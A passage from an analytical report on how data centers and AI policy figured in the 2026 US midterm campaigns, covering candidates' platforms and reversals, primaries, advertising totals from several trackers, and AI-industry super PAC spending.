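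- Every agreement carries penalties that someone can enforce.

These conditions would make data centers more expensive but would not stop anyone from building one. El-Sayed went further in July, at a rally near the site where OpenAI and Oracle were building a data center in Saline Township. Axios reported that he called for state and federal moratoriums, but in excerpts his campaign published as *ICYMI* (2026), he said a moratorium made sense for a state or local government and asked for "guardrails" at the federal level. The campaign's text is the better guide to his position, which would leave the decision to halt construction to state and local officials rather than US senators.

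The second document, *First, Do No Harm* (2026), came out in June. It contains 22 proposals, according to the campaign's announcement, *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026). Five concern control of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Publicly appointed or elected members would hold most seats on these companies' boards, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell their controlling interests in these companies. Six more concern ownership and work. El-Sayed supports a bill by Sanders that would transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to the public, and he would use the returns to pay every American an annual dividend. He would also tax automation for each worker's worth of labor AI replaces, and spend the money on education, wage insurance and loans to small businesses.

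The other 11 proposals concern safety and misuse. A federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would test advanced models before companies could release them, and independent testers would try to provoke the models into deception and manipulation. Companies would have to meet standards for explaining how their models reach decisions. An AI system used to build other AI would face the same safety review as the models it produces. El-Sayed also wants a binding international treaty that would cover AI above a certain level of computing power and authorize pauses in dangerous development.

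Some of these ideas conflict. If the public owned half of the AI companies and received a dividend from their profits, a safety rule that delayed a profitable model would cost every voter money. The government would also depend on income from the companies it regulated. The automation tax would be hard to apply to a company that bought an AI system and then hired 50 fewer people over the next three years, because, unlike layoffs, this leaves no record.

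El-Sayed had more policy on AI than almost anyone else running, with 30 numbered or bulleted proposals across the two documents. That is evidence that he took the subject seriously, but even he did not present it as one of the main reasons to vote for him. In the same speech in Saline Township, he said he was running on "money out of politics, money in your pocket, Medicare for All", and he mentioned data centers as an example of the first.

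Republicans who wrote about AI concentrated on China and national security. Morse summarized their message for Desjardins and Anderson as the need to beat China and be first in the world. This platform would require much less new law than El-Sayed's. The government would keep its rules light, companies would build quickly, and the pledge on electricity costs is supposed to satisfy the neighbors. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, a White House official said that Democrats wanted to "weaken America's competitive edge over China in the AI race." Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said while campaigning in Michigan that communities had real concerns but that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect right now."

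The argument about China is stronger against a national moratorium than against a state one. A company that can't build in New York can build in another state, leaving the country with about the same computing capacity. Under a national moratorium, the company would have to build abroad or not at all. El-Sayed's answer is a treaty modeled on Cold War nuclear weapons verification, which would make it less dangerous to slow down. But the treaty would limit China only if China joined, and El-Sayed doesn't explain in his document what the United States should do if China refused.

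### Jobs, taxes and electricity bills

Trump told an audience that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center, because the jobs and tax payments were enormous. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, agreed that the state could have the economic benefits while lawmakers dealt with voters' concerns. He opposed a yearlong moratorium, but told people at an event in Naples, Florida, "I don't want it near your home."

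Data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim, Desjardins and Anderson reported. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different jobs. Building a large data center employs electricians, pipefitters and laborers, but a much smaller staff maintains the machines once construction ends. A building trades union that expects years of work from a series of projects and a neighbor who expects few permanent jobs can both be right.

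Opponents of data centers also point to the jobs that AI might eliminate. Semafor's reporter argued that blocking an oil pipeline stops a few thousand jobs, while blocking data centers could prevent the loss of millions. This works better as an explanation of the politics than as a prediction. A company in Wisconsin can use an AI model that runs in Virginia, so blocking a data center in Wisconsin does not protect the state's office workers.

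Whether Trump's claim about taxes is true depends on which government collects them. A town can receive property tax from a data center while the state exempts the equipment inside it from sales tax. Ohio's estimated loss of more than $1 billion in a year is a reason to doubt that data centers are a good deal for state budgets, although the estimate includes tax on any projects that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

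The effect on electricity bills is harder to determine, because a data center can either raise or lower them. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it costs the utility $100 million a year, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents, because the new customer helps pay for the existing grid. If serving it requires new lines and power plants that cost $400 million a year, the average price rises to about 11.7 cents. Other customers then pay more unless the utility charges the data center for the difference.

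Proposals to make data centers pay their own way are meant for the second case. They would work well for a power line that serves a single building, but less well where utilities buy electricity on a shared market. There, a large new buyer can raise the price for everyone even after paying for its own connection. A data center mostly avoids this problem if it also builds enough generation to cover its demand. PJM runs such a market, which is consistent with the link Matthew DeCourcey found there between data centers and higher prices.

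Opponents' strongest claim about electricity bills is that data center growth could raise them in the future. Companies had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, over five times its record peak, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Texas Governor. About 90% of the requests came from data centers. Developers can file requests for projects they never build, so most of that demand may never appear. But even a fifth would roughly equal the grid's current record peak. Studies of past bills can't rule out higher prices from growth on that scale.

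Many voters were judging from their own experience. Morse said some people had seen their bills "skyrocket" when a data center went up nearby. The data center may have been the cause. But electricity prices were rising faster than inflation across the country, so many people near a new data center would have seen a higher bill anyway.

### Governors and nominees who reversed

Several politicians who had welcomed data centers as an economic success were restricting them within about a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times article, reported many of these reversals. Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* traced the change in Ohio.

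| Politician | Earlier position | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott, Republican governor of Texas | In late 2025, said that a $40 billion Google investment made Texas "the epicenter of AI development" | Paused approvals until the state had audited proposed data centers |
| Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor of Pennsylvania | In June 2025, was "proud" of a $20 billion Amazon investment | Imposed what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" |
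| Vivek Ramaswamy, Republican nominee for governor of Ohio | In 2025, wanted friendlier rules for companies building data centers | Proposed a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules |
| Tom Tiffany, Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin | A few months earlier, called data centers "exciting new technology" | Wanted to repeal tax incentives |

New York was the first state to act. At the end of its 2026 session, the legislature passed a bill by state senator Kristen Gonzalez that would impose a one-year halt on new permits for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts. The bill would also require environmental assessments, labor protections and separate electricity and water rates, according to *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, from the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work.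 On July 14 she issued an executive order instead.

Hochul's order was narrower than early reports suggested. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) that Hochul had paused only certain state environmental permits, and only for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. She exempted buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Local governments could keep issuing their own permits, so a company that needed no state environmental permit could still build.

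The pause may also last longer than the expected "up to a year." The order keeps it in place until the state completes a study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities, and sets no deadline for that study.

Hochul's order carried less economic risk in New York than it would have in Virginia or Texas. Companies had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centers in New York, but the state had not attracted the largest ones. Hochul was running for reelection against Bruce Blakeman, a Republican who opposed a statewide moratorium and wanted local governments to make their own deals with companies. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed a moratorium that would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

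Gonzalez stood beside Hochul at the signing, then toured the state to press her to sign the stricter bill too. That bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on December 2, a month after the election, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

On June 10, Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. On August 3, he ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the grid and said that none could move forward until regulators had finished it. Companies had to report their tax breaks, power use, water use, owners and plans to limit noise and traffic. Abbott said he ordered the audit because the state lacked this information. Regulators had surveyed 377 companies about water and power, and only 28 had answered. Abbott told an interviewer that the companies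 had "dug their own graves" by failing to work with state and local governments.

The pause had large gaps. The Texas Tribune noted that data centers with their own power plants could avoid the usual connection to the grid, and that the grid doesn't cover El Paso, where companies had several large projects. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the state had already planned to audit some of the proposals. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said that his pause "could be for one day". Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted the legislature to pass a law. The industry's trade group was less worried and hoped that the audit would separate responsible developers from the rest.

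Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that the grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December. Texas environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18, 15 days after the election, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) and Rains' *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026). Hinojosa's supporters would have predicted this timing, but Abbott's own schedule also roughly implied it, so it doesn't show that the pause was only for the campaign.

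Shapiro signed his order in Pennsylvania on August 18, saying he had heard the public "loud and clear" and wanted to stop "predatory developers". The order set new rules for how the state authorizes data centers and how companies develop them. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro then called Garrity the "number one fan of data centers" in a television ad.

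In Ohio, the nominees for governor ended up with similar positions on data centers. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed a "conditional moratorium" in July and said that Ohio couldn't trust Ramaswamy to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires". In early August, Ramaswamy called for new legislation and a moratorium until it passed. He also wanted companies to cover the power bills of people living near a data center, Keith reported. Ramaswamy said that data centers were the second most common top concern he heard from Ohioans, after property taxes. This was an unusual claim from a candidate who had supported the industry, but he made it while explaining his own change of position.

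Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent, called in August for a one-year moratorium on data centers in Michigan but opposed a federal ban. E&E News' *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* described this as a massive shift that separated him from most Republicans and even many Democrats. Rogers was running for the US Senate, where he would have no vote on a state moratorium, so by supporting one he showed voters whose side he was on without committing himself to do anything in office.

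### Republicans' change of tone and the Husted memo

These reversals may not be typical. On August 23, the Post published an analysis by Jeremy Merrill that covered many more politicians. Unlike the website count, it measured tone, estimating whether each party's newsletters and social media posts about data centers were more positive or more negative. According to Brookings, the analysis covered 2024 to 2026.

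Published summaries of Merrill's results conflict. Brookings wrote that both parties had become more negative and that Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Merrill's colleague Morse told Desjardins and Anderson that Republicans had "finally flipped over" to being more negative than positive, "following the Democrats". FlowingData, a site about data and charts, wrote that Democrats had been negative since 2025 and were becoming more so, while Republicans had been positive until they turned negative at the beginning of 2026.

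Morse and FlowingData are probably right that Democrats turned against data centers before Republicans did. That alone doesn't disprove Brookings' version, because Republicans could have turned later and still ended up more negative. But FlowingData also noted that Democrats kept getting more negative and that the Republican line on the Post's chart might be starting to rise again. Brookings may have confused how negative each party was with how much its views had changed. Republicans started out more positive, so they could have moved further than Democrats without ending up more negative.

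The date when Republican messages turned from positive to negative is less certain. Morse placed it in the few weeks before August 26, several months later than FlowingData did. Both dates could be right if Republican messages were close to evenly balanced for much of 2026, because the balance could then have turned negative more than once. A later date fits the reversals by Abbott, Ramaswamy and Rogers better.

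Merrill's analysis covers only how politicians who wrote about data centers described them, so a party's average can turn negative because its critics start posting more, even if nobody changes position. Some Republicans clearly did change position. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, told NPR (2026) that Republican incumbents and nominees wanted to slow data centers down "because they can see so many of their own voters are opposed." He contrasted them with Trump, who still urged states to build data centers but admitted that they could "use a little public relations help."

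The clearest sign of Republican worry was a one-page memo about Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, which reporters obtained on August 19. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, had written it for AI companies. Husted had supported tax breaks for data centers as lieutenant governor, and his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, was calling him "the face of data centers" in ads. The committee wrote that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race, calling them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It warned that if he lost, other politicians would take his defeat as a lesson.

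This is stronger evidence of salience than a line on a website, because the committee ranked data centers above every other issue in one race. But the committee also wanted the industry to fund an advertising campaign, and AI companies were more likely to do so if they believed they were about to cost Republicans a Senate seat. Blaming the industry's "toxic brand" also protected the committee and Husted from blame if he lost. One Republican operative told Axios that party groups, including the committee, had raised money from technology companies for months and should spend it on the races.

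By August 27, Republican officials had acted on the warning and were urging candidates to fit their positions to local concerns about electricity, water and development, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026). This advice let candidates disagree with Trump on data centers without the party publicly breaking with him.

### The summer primaries

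Primaries are a useful test because the candidates share a party, so party loyalty can't decide the result. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong had called for a statewide moratorium since January 6, when her campaign published *Hong Campaign Calls for AI Data Center Construction Moratorium* (2026). At one forum, she was the only candidate to hold up a "yes" paddle on pausing data centers. In late July, the state's most respected pollster gave her a 22-point lead, Semafor reported. In the same polling, 88% of Democrats said the downsides of data centers outweighed the benefits.

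Hong narrowly lost to Crowley on August 11. She received less than half the vote, so if 88% of primary voters shared the view in the poll, at least 38% of primary voters disliked data centers and still voted for someone else. Their dislike of data centers did not decide their vote. They also had less reason to vote on this issue than the moratorium alone suggests, because all of Hong's rivals had promised to end tax incentives and require union labor.

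The field had also changed late in the race. Former lieutenant governor Mandela Barnes dropped out, and Crowley restarted his suspended campaign with the support of Governor Tony Evers. This gave Democrats who worried that a socialist would lose in November an obvious alternative. Hong's early rise is still some evidence that the issue helped her, since it brought her attention and rural supporters, but it wasn't enough for her to win.

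A week earlier, on August 4, El-Sayed had narrowly beaten Representative Haley Stevens in Michigan. E&E News' *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test* had presented the contest as a crucial test of whether a crackdown on data centers could help in a close statewide race. Stevens talked about protecting residents from new costs but not about limiting construction, and El-Sayed's campaign attacked her for taking $47,500 from the utility DTE over her career. But Keith reported that data centers were not central to El-Sayed's pitch. Voters could also have chosen him because they wanted Medicare for All or a candidate who refused corporate money. McMorrow's withdrawal also left her supporters to choose between the remaining two.

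William Lawrence's victory in Michigan's 7th District on the same day is better evidence that the issue can help a candidate win. He focused his first television ad, in June, on data centers, and said that opposition to them was "number one in terms of intensity" in the district. But other factors may also have helped him. He was a founder of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group with its own network of activists, and his two Democratic opponents, both more moderate than he was, could have split the votes of people who wanted neither a moratorium nor a progressive.

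Republican voters in Wyoming also nominated an opponent of data centers. Chuck Gray won the August 18 primary for the state's open House seat after running ads that promised to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, a position closer to Sanders's than to Trump's. Gray was already Wyoming's secretary of state, so most voters knew his name before they saw the ads.

The primary defeat of J. Stuart Adams, the Republican president of the Utah Senate, suggests that supporting data centers also carries political risk. On May 23, demonstrators had gathered at the state capitol to oppose the Stratos data center, a project in Box Elder County that covers about 40,000 acres, almost three times the area of Manhattan. Brookings puts its speculated power use at 9 gigawatts. Voters may have punished Adams for his earlier support of data centers or distrusted his late change of image. But other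 issues may also have contributed to his defeat, since the leader of a legislative chamber answers for years of decisions on many subjects, and turnout in a primary for one state Senate seat is low enough that a few hundred people with an unrelated grievance can affect the result.

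## What campaigns paid to advertise, up to November 2026

Advertising shows a campaign's priorities better than its website does, because a campaign that buys airtime to talk about data centers can't spend the same money on health care. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) points out that campaigns also test a message in polls before they spend heavily on it. The group wants Democrats to campaign against the large technology companies, so it had a reason to find that this message works, but its point about testing is sound.

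Ad spending reflects what strategists believe about voters, and strategists can be wrong. Campaigns also spend most of their ad money on close races, so ads are a poor guide to what matters in safe districts.

### From $45 million to $173 million

MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported NPR's analysis of data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. Over $22 million of this supported Republicans and over $21 million supported Democrats. Democrats ran 127 different ads and Republicans ran 67, so average spending per ad was about twice as high for Republicans.

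Ads mentioned data centers a handful of times in January, 62 times in June, more than 110 times in July and about 164 times in August. The three summer months add up to more than 330, but the two parties ran only 194 ads between them, so these can't be counts of new ads. An ad that ran in both July and August was probably counted in both months.

The parties spent nearly equal amounts mainly because of one Republican primary. Georgia's race for governor drew $12.8 million in spending on nine ads. Six of them attacked Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost a June runoff to the health care billionaire Rick Jackson. More than half of Republican spending on these ads was in Georgia. Outside Georgia, Republicans spent at most about $11 million and Democrats at least $18 million.

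By the end of October, Democrats had spent $140 million on general election ads about data centers, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million, according to AdImpact figures reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). NPR's $45 million total includes the primaries, and some August ads may be counted in both totals. Spending for the whole year, excluding the last three days before the election, was therefore between $173 million and $218 million.

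These large sums were a small part of all election advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that studies political ads, counted $2.98 billion of advertising for the House, the Senate and governor from January 2025 to August 9, 2026. NPR's $45 million is about 1.5% of that. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total above $7 billion by late October, so advertisers had spent about $4 billion in 11 weeks. If all of the $173 million for ads on data centers had been spent in those weeks, it would be about 4% of that $4 billion, nearly three times the earlier share. Some of it was spent earlier, so the true share was a little lower. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives AdImpact's final figure for political advertising of every kind as more than $12 billion, and data centers accounted for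 less than 2% of that.

Even these percentages can overstate the attention that data centers received, because an ad's full cost counts if the ad mentions them at all. Believe in Wisconsin, a political action committee, spent $634,795 in August on an ad promising that David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor, would lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centers from raising energy bills. NPR's total includes all $634,795, although much of the ad was about housing and prices in general.

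The share also varied widely between states. About $95 million of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, much of it to attack Jon Husted, and Republicans spent nothing. Figures in the late October release and in Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) imply that the Democratic side spent about $117 million on Ohio's Senate race between September 8 and October 25. The $28 million equals almost a quarter of that amount, but the actual share of Democratic Senate advertising must be lower, since some of the money went to other Ohio races and some of the Senate advertising ran before September. Even so, data centers were probably one of the main subjects of the Democratic campaign in Ohio, unlike in most of the country.

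Almost all of the $173 million paid for criticism. When Axios asked AdImpact for commercials that made an overtly positive case for data centers, the firm could not identify one, although in August it had described such an ad from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. The industry mostly made its case outside the elections. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) reported that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include leaders from Microsoft, Google and Meta, had set up groups such as Oregon Connects and Texas Connects. In their ads, these groups said that data centers were committed to paying their own costs, but candidates evidently did not want to repeat the claim in their own ads.

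### Data centers beside immigration, policing and prices

On August 13, the Wesleyan Media Project published a ranking of subjects in television ads. Its coders recorded the subjects mentioned in each ad that AdImpact had collected, and the project calculated how often ads on each subject aired on local broadcast stations between January 1, 2025, and August 2, 2026. The table gives the share of each party's airings that mentioned each subject.

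| Subject | Democratic ads, Senate | Republican ads, Senate | Democratic ads, House | Republican ads, House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 28.6% | 37.7% | 26.0% | 40.2% |
| Policing and racial violence | 30.5% | 36.1% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Cost of living | 28.2% | 10.0% | 36.2% | 19.4% |
| Energy policy | 14.8% | not in the top 15 | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| AI or data centers | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 |
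| Subject in 15th place | 11.5% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 9.0% |

If the coders had a separate category for data centers, its share was no higher than the one in the last row. Data centers would then have appeared in at most 11.5% of Democratic airings in Senate races, for example, compared with about 30% for policing. In August, immigration made up a much larger share of both parties' advertising than data centers did.

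But the ranking missed most of the places where data center ads ran. It covers only House and Senate races, while NPR found that about $32 million of the $45 million was spent on races for governor. It leaves out digital and streaming ads, which together made up 40% of spending on election ads. It also starts in January 2025, long before most campaigns had thought of the subject, and stops just before August, the busiest month in NPR's data.

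Some data center ads also raised the figures for other subjects, because Wesleyan's coders could record more than one subject per ad. An ad blaming a data center for higher electric bills, for example, could also count toward energy policy and the cost of living. After Labor Day, the project found that the cost of living and taxes had become the top subjects in congressional ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) found that 30% of pro-Democratic airings in Senate races mentioned government ethics between September 7 and October 11, up from 2% in the same weeks of 2024.

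Democrats connected all of these themes to data centers. The ads the Tech Oversight Project collected most often linked data centers and large technology companies to high prices or to corruption in Washington. In an ad, Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, said the companies' data centers were raising residents' bills. The ad can count as evidence that the cost of living mattered, that data centers mattered, or both. Peltola's campaign may have chosen data centers because voters already cared about their bills and wanted someone to blame.

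Data centers were a less prominent subject in AdImpact's own ranking than in NPR's analysis of the firm's data. The *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), which AdImpact published in August, counted $7.6 million of broadcast ads on data centers and ranked the subject 43rd out of 78, between foreign policy and fundraising. The firm's reviewers tag each ad with up to three subjects, so an ad that mentions data centers in passing, after immigration, crime and taxes, would add to NPR's total but not to AdImpact's.

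The restriction to broadcast explains part of the gap between $7.6 million and $45 million. Broadcast made up about 46% of election ad spending, so if data center ads followed the usual pattern, about $20 million of NPR's total went to broadcast. The limit of three subjects probably explains most of the remaining difference. Friends of Byron Donalds, a PAC supporting the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, paid over $2.5 million to air an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centers that raise utility rates. AdImpact lists Sherrod Brown as the top advertiser on the subject, at $2.4 million, and doesn't include the Florida group among the top advertisers. Its reviewers may have tagged the ad with other subjects, or much of the money may have gone to cable and streaming.

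Advertising about data centers was also spreading quickly. AdImpact found 42 different broadcast ads on the subject in the first half of 2026 and 55 in July and August. A ranking for the whole cycle would have been slow to reflect this increase because it gives later ads no extra weight.

### More than 700 campaigns with digital ads

The Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, searched YouTube and Meta's platforms, such as Facebook, for ads that mentioned data centers and found 717 campaigns that had run at least one. The count includes candidates for county commissions and city councils, who rarely advertise on television. Greenwood (2026) reported the results on September 28 in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*.

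Of the 685 campaigns that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centers or called for more regulation, and 10 defended them. Greenwood counts 342 Democratic campaigns, 236 Republican and 58 independent or nonpartisan. These add up to 636, so the split by party probably covers only the critics. If so, Republicans ran more than a third of the campaigns against data centers online, a much larger share than their 16% of the money in AdImpact's general election total.

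Together, the 717 campaigns spent about $3.26 million on these ads, but most spent less than $500 each. The five biggest spenders accounted for 43% of the total, led by Brown's Senate campaign at $437,238. Spending less than $500 shows little more commitment to the subject than a line on a website, although a candidate for a county board may have only a few thousand dollars for the whole race.

The Tech Oversight Project counted races, so its result is easier to compare with the Post's 40%. From July 1 to October 30, its staff searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts and the public ad libraries of Meta and Google for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online". They found ads with such terms in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor.

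That is about 27% of the 506 races for those offices. The share was 23% for House races and about half for both Senate and governor's races. The group found fewer races than the Post did, even though its search terms went well beyond data centers to include surveillance and children's safety online. This suggests that many candidates who listed AI or data centers on their websites did not think the subject was worth paying to advertise. The comparison is rough, because the group could not search streaming television and says it missed some ads.

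The group found these ads in every governor's race that the Cook Political Report, which rates how close elections are, called a toss-up, and in 86% of toss-up Senate races. This is partly because close races have more ads. A close Senate race may have a hundred different ads and a safe House race two or three, so the close race is much more likely to have at least one on any given subject. A similar search for "veterans" or "taxes" might also have found ads in nearly every toss-up.

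Democrats ran the ads in 125 races and Republicans in 28, including 17 races where both parties ran them. Seven of those 17 were races for governor, where neither candidate could easily leave the subject to the other because a governor has some power over whether companies can build.

| Count | What it counted | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, in MPR News | Money for any ad that mentions data centers | House, Senate and governor, January to August | More than $45 million |
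| Otterbein and Thompson | Money for ads about data centers | General election, to late October | $173 million |
| AdImpact | Money for ads with data centers among up to three subjects | Broadcast television, to August | $7.6 million, 43rd of 78 subjects |
| Wesleyan Media Project | Share of airings that mention each subject | Broadcast television, House and Senate, January 2025 to August 2, 2026 | Not in the top 15 |
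| Absecon, in Greenwood | Campaigns with at least one ad | Meta and YouTube, all offices, to September | 717 campaigns |
| Tech Oversight Project | Races with at least one ad on technology companies | Television, radio and digital, July 1 to October 30 | 136 races |

All of these counts can be right, because some measure how many campaigns used the subject and others measure how much they used it. Suppose 500 local campaigns each spend $400 on Facebook ads about data centers, and one Senate campaign spends $2 million on television ads about immigration. Data centers would lead by 500 to 1 in number of campaigns, while immigration would lead by 10 to 1 in spending. The 40% figure also counts how widely candidates used the subject, so the Absecon and Tech Oversight counts support it much better than the Wesleyan ranking does. But spending and airings are the measures that show how campaigns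 weighed data centers against other subjects. On those measures, data centers were well behind the leading issues in August and had gained a lot of ground by October.

### The AI industry's own money

AI companies and their investors also paid for election ads, mostly through super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* describes the backers and opposing aims of the two largest super PAC networks.

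Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wants one national set of AI rules and opposes state laws that it thinks would slow the industry down. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, gave $20 million in February to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI unless Congress passes adequate safeguards of its own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for election spending, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network.

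Voters could easily have seen ads from AI-linked super PACs without learning that the AI industry had paid for them. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received more than $2.8 million in support from these groups. The groups had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, and their ads did not mention AI. Political Bytes (2026), summarizing an NBC News report, listed immigration and health care as the ads' usual subjects and described a common tactic in which a group that cares about one issue campaigns on another that matters more to voters.

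ArcaMax reported in June that both networks had largely avoided ads about AI. The industry had a second reason to avoid the subject, however much voters cared about it, because its support for lighter regulation was unpopular. That doesn't explain why Public First avoided it too, since large majorities told pollsters they wanted more regulation of AI and Public First could have advertised its candidates' support for it. The people with the most money at stake in AI policy, who also had good polling, had apparently concluded that the subject would not move many votes in a primary. This is some of the best evidence that AI itself, as distinct from data centers, had low salience in the first half of 2026.

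### The Bores primary

The two networks mostly stayed out of each other's races. The exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. The act requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and Public First defended him.

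An early ad against Bores argued that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." The attacks then moved to immigration. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data analysis company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. NBC News reported that Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, ran an ad telling voters that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE." Bores said he had left Palantir because he objected to that work. One of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, supported the group running the ad. Public First's affiliate replied with ads about "right-wing billionaires" who thought they could buy the seat.

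By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. A single new member of the House would have had little power over AI policy. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told NPR that the money was meant to show other politicians what happened to a candidate who supported strict rules. NPR reported before the vote that the ads seemed mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field.

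The June 23 vote was a poor test of opinion on AI, because much of the advertising aimed at Manhattan Democrats was about ICE and billionaires instead. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said the next day that candidates who wanted AI safety rules "were far from silenced" by the primaries, and that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. If so, Leading the Future's spending drew attention to AI even though its ads avoided the subject.

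### What the AI groups spent in the end

The two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Most observers expected them to spend heavily in the fall. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Leading the Future still had $31 million on hand.

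They spent much less than that suggested. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put total spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs in federal races at $250 million by November 3. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170.5 million of it, which leaves about $80 million for AI groups of all kinds. In mid-August the figure was $55.5 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), plus more than $20 million in state races, mostly from Meta and Google. By comparison, campaigns and other groups paid more than $160 million for ads about data centers in the general election alone.

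Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) seems to conflict with this, as it says that nearly three-quarters of the cryptocurrency and AI industries' money went to competitive races. But cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race, enough to dominate any combined figure.

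Sledge writes that the industry retreated because it had discovered how much people disliked it. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors campaign money, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Another explanation is that a few million dollars can have a large effect in a safe district's primary, which decides who goes to Congress, but little effect in a Senate race where the two sides spend $100 million in two weeks. Backing one party's nominee in a close race also antagonizes the other party, which is a poor strategy for a group that wants bipartisan legislation.

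Both explanations are probably partly right. The second applied equally in the spring, when observers still expected a large fall campaign, so it can't explain a change of plan. The first fits the timing better, since opposition to data centers grew quickly over the summer. But Sledge's evidence for it is the opinion of outside observers, and none of the super PACs gave it as their reason.

A few groups spent on close Senate races. The largest sum was nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost, and some of it went to her primary runoff. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. The group spent $81,000 on the race, where all advertisers together spent $34 million in two weeks of October.

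### The $4 million test in four House districts

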